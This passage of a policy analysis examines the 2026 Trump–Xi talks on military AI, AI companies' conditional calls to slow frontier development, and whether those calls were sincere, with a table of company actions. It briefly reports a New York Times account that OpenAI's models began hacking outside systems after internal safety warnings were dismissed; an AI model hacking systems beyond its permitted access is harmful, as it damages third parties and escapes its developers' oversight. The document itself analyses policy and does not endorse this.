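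The agreement on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on November 19 did not cover the pace of development. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader deal on AI safety management. It gave no details about the guardrails, and Trump's remarks the same day make a real limit on development unlikely.

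Xi's position only slightly weakens the prediction that China would reject any limit. The country that is behind gains more from slowing the leader, and Xi risked nothing by making his appeal while Trump was refusing. A detailed Chinese offer that included inspections would be much stronger evidence.

The US government tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two sides left the dispute unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the two countries' truce. American policy in November therefore resembled parts of Amodei's proposal, combining safety talks with firm export controls, and he praised the incident channel in his follow-up essay. But the policy did not try to slow frontier AI development,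 which was the purpose of his plan.

### What did the companies do?

The companies didn't get the coordination they asked for, so their own conduct is the best evidence of how sincere the request was. The table lists the main actions that the accord's six signatories, or individual developers, took around the time of the call. The costs are estimates based on what each action involves.

| Action | Who | Did it depend on others? | Likely cost |
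|---|---|---|---|
| Paused parts of frontier development after the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | No | Lost research time, of unknown length |
| Gave embedded evaluators access | Anthropic | No | Staff time, and the risk of embarrassing findings |
| Signed the White House accord | Six companies | No | Small, since it is voluntary |
| Postponed its sale of shares to the public | OpenAI | No | Later access to public investors |
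| Proposed a law with limits on speed | Anthropic | Yes, on Congress | Large if it passed, almost none if it didn't |

OpenAI's partial pause, which came before Amodei's essay, shows that a developer can stop some work without an agreement. But OpenAI paused in response to a particular failure, and it released GPT-6 Astra soon afterward.

Anthropic's evaluators had begun work by November. In the follow-up essay, Amodei outlined a possible federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. The speed limits are the most important addition to his June proposal, which would let the government block a dangerous model once a developer had built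 it. Speed limits would apply earlier, to the research that produces the model.

Meanwhile, the companies kept raising money and launching products. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Halfway through Altman's presentation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

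Altman said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions." At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," Basu reported.

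A company can raise money and still sincerely want a slowdown. Safety research also needs chips and staff, and a company that can't pay for them won't be at the frontier to slow it. But people who buy shares at these prices expect rapid growth and could lose a great deal from a slowdown lasting a year or two. Altman's explanation for the delay suggests he sees this conflict too, since it implies that public shareholders might make cautious decisions harder.

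### Does race framing now bind the companies?

On one reading, the companies spent two years telling Washington that it had to beat China, and the president then used the same argument to refuse them. His remark that "whoever wins AI wins" supports this reading, since it is a blunt version of what the companies had told the White House in 2025.

Trump also reversed a main part of the argument for a slowdown. Anthropic had argued in May that a large American lead would allow the country to be cautious. Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot," and treats this as a reason not to slow down. Amodei can reply that a lead is worth having only if the country uses some of it for safety, but he can't reject Trump's premise that the lead matters, because he also believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Their disagreement is over how much of the lead to give up, which is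 harder for Amodei to win than an argument about whether the lead matters, especially as nobody can measure the lead precisely.

However, there is little evidence that the companies' own words caused the refusal, and Trump might have given the same answer if Amodei had never mentioned China. Trump had made AI dominance official policy before the companies sent their replies in 2025. He also dismisses the danger as a hoax and is concerned for American companies' business, so he would have reason to refuse a slowdown even if China had no AI industry.

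The argument that the US is in a race with China gives the government a reason to refuse a common limit, but Trump's refusal doesn't prevent a developer from delaying its own next model. Developers avoid such delays mostly because they fear losing customers to American competitors. The race with China therefore helps explain why companies failed to get coordination from Washington, but it explains much less about why each of them kept building.

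### Or is the call cheap?

The more cynical reading is that the executives offered to slow down on conditions they did not expect to be met. The expected cost of a conditional promise depends on how likely that is. Suppose a slowdown would cost a company $10 billion in lost profit. If the company sees a 5% chance that its rivals and the government will agree, its promise has an expected cost of $500 million, compared with $5 billion at a 50% chance. Employees, customers and regulators credit the company with acting responsibly as soon as it makes the promise.

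Several facts fit this reading. The July signatories asked nobody to slow down. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of his steps might be much harder to achieve than others. By then, Trump had spent a year and a half promising American dominance. After Trump refused, the companies signed an accord that set no limit on speed and went on launching products and seeking investors.

A leading company might profit from a slowdown if its conditions were met. A shared limit on the pace of development could preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic near the top, and Amodei wrote that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. This profit motive can't explain why Altman and Musk agreed, unless they expected to use the time to catch up. It also doesn't explain why hundreds of people at rival companies signed under their own names, when many of them own shares whose value depends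 on fast growth.

We would also expect a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma to set conditions for slowing down. If slowing down alone would lose the market to less careful rivals and make nobody safer, an honest executive would ask for coordination in the same words as a cynical one. We therefore can't judge a company's sincerity from its words or its refusal to stop alone. Actions that require a sacrifice and don't depend on anyone else are better evidence.

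By that standard, the suspicion is strongest for the promise to join a global agreement, which has not required the companies to give up anything so far. It is weakest for Anthropic's decision to let in evaluators who can report incidents the company would rather keep quiet, since no law or competitor required it to. OpenAI's partial pause and postponed share sale fall in between, because the company had its own reasons for both after such a public failure. None of these measures requires a company to give up nearly as much as slowing frontier development for a year would.

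Amodei's proposed law would bind Anthropic and its American rivals whether or not China agreed to anything, so he can't use a Chinese refusal as an excuse to abandon it. But supporting the law requires little of Anthropic until Congress is likely to pass it. If a bill with a real speed limit came close to a vote, the company would have to decide whether to spend money and risk political goodwill defending that limit, when its new shareholders might want it removed.

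The two readings can both be true. If years of describing AI as a race with China helped make Washington unwilling to negotiate a limit, they also made it less likely that anyone would hold the companies to their offer.
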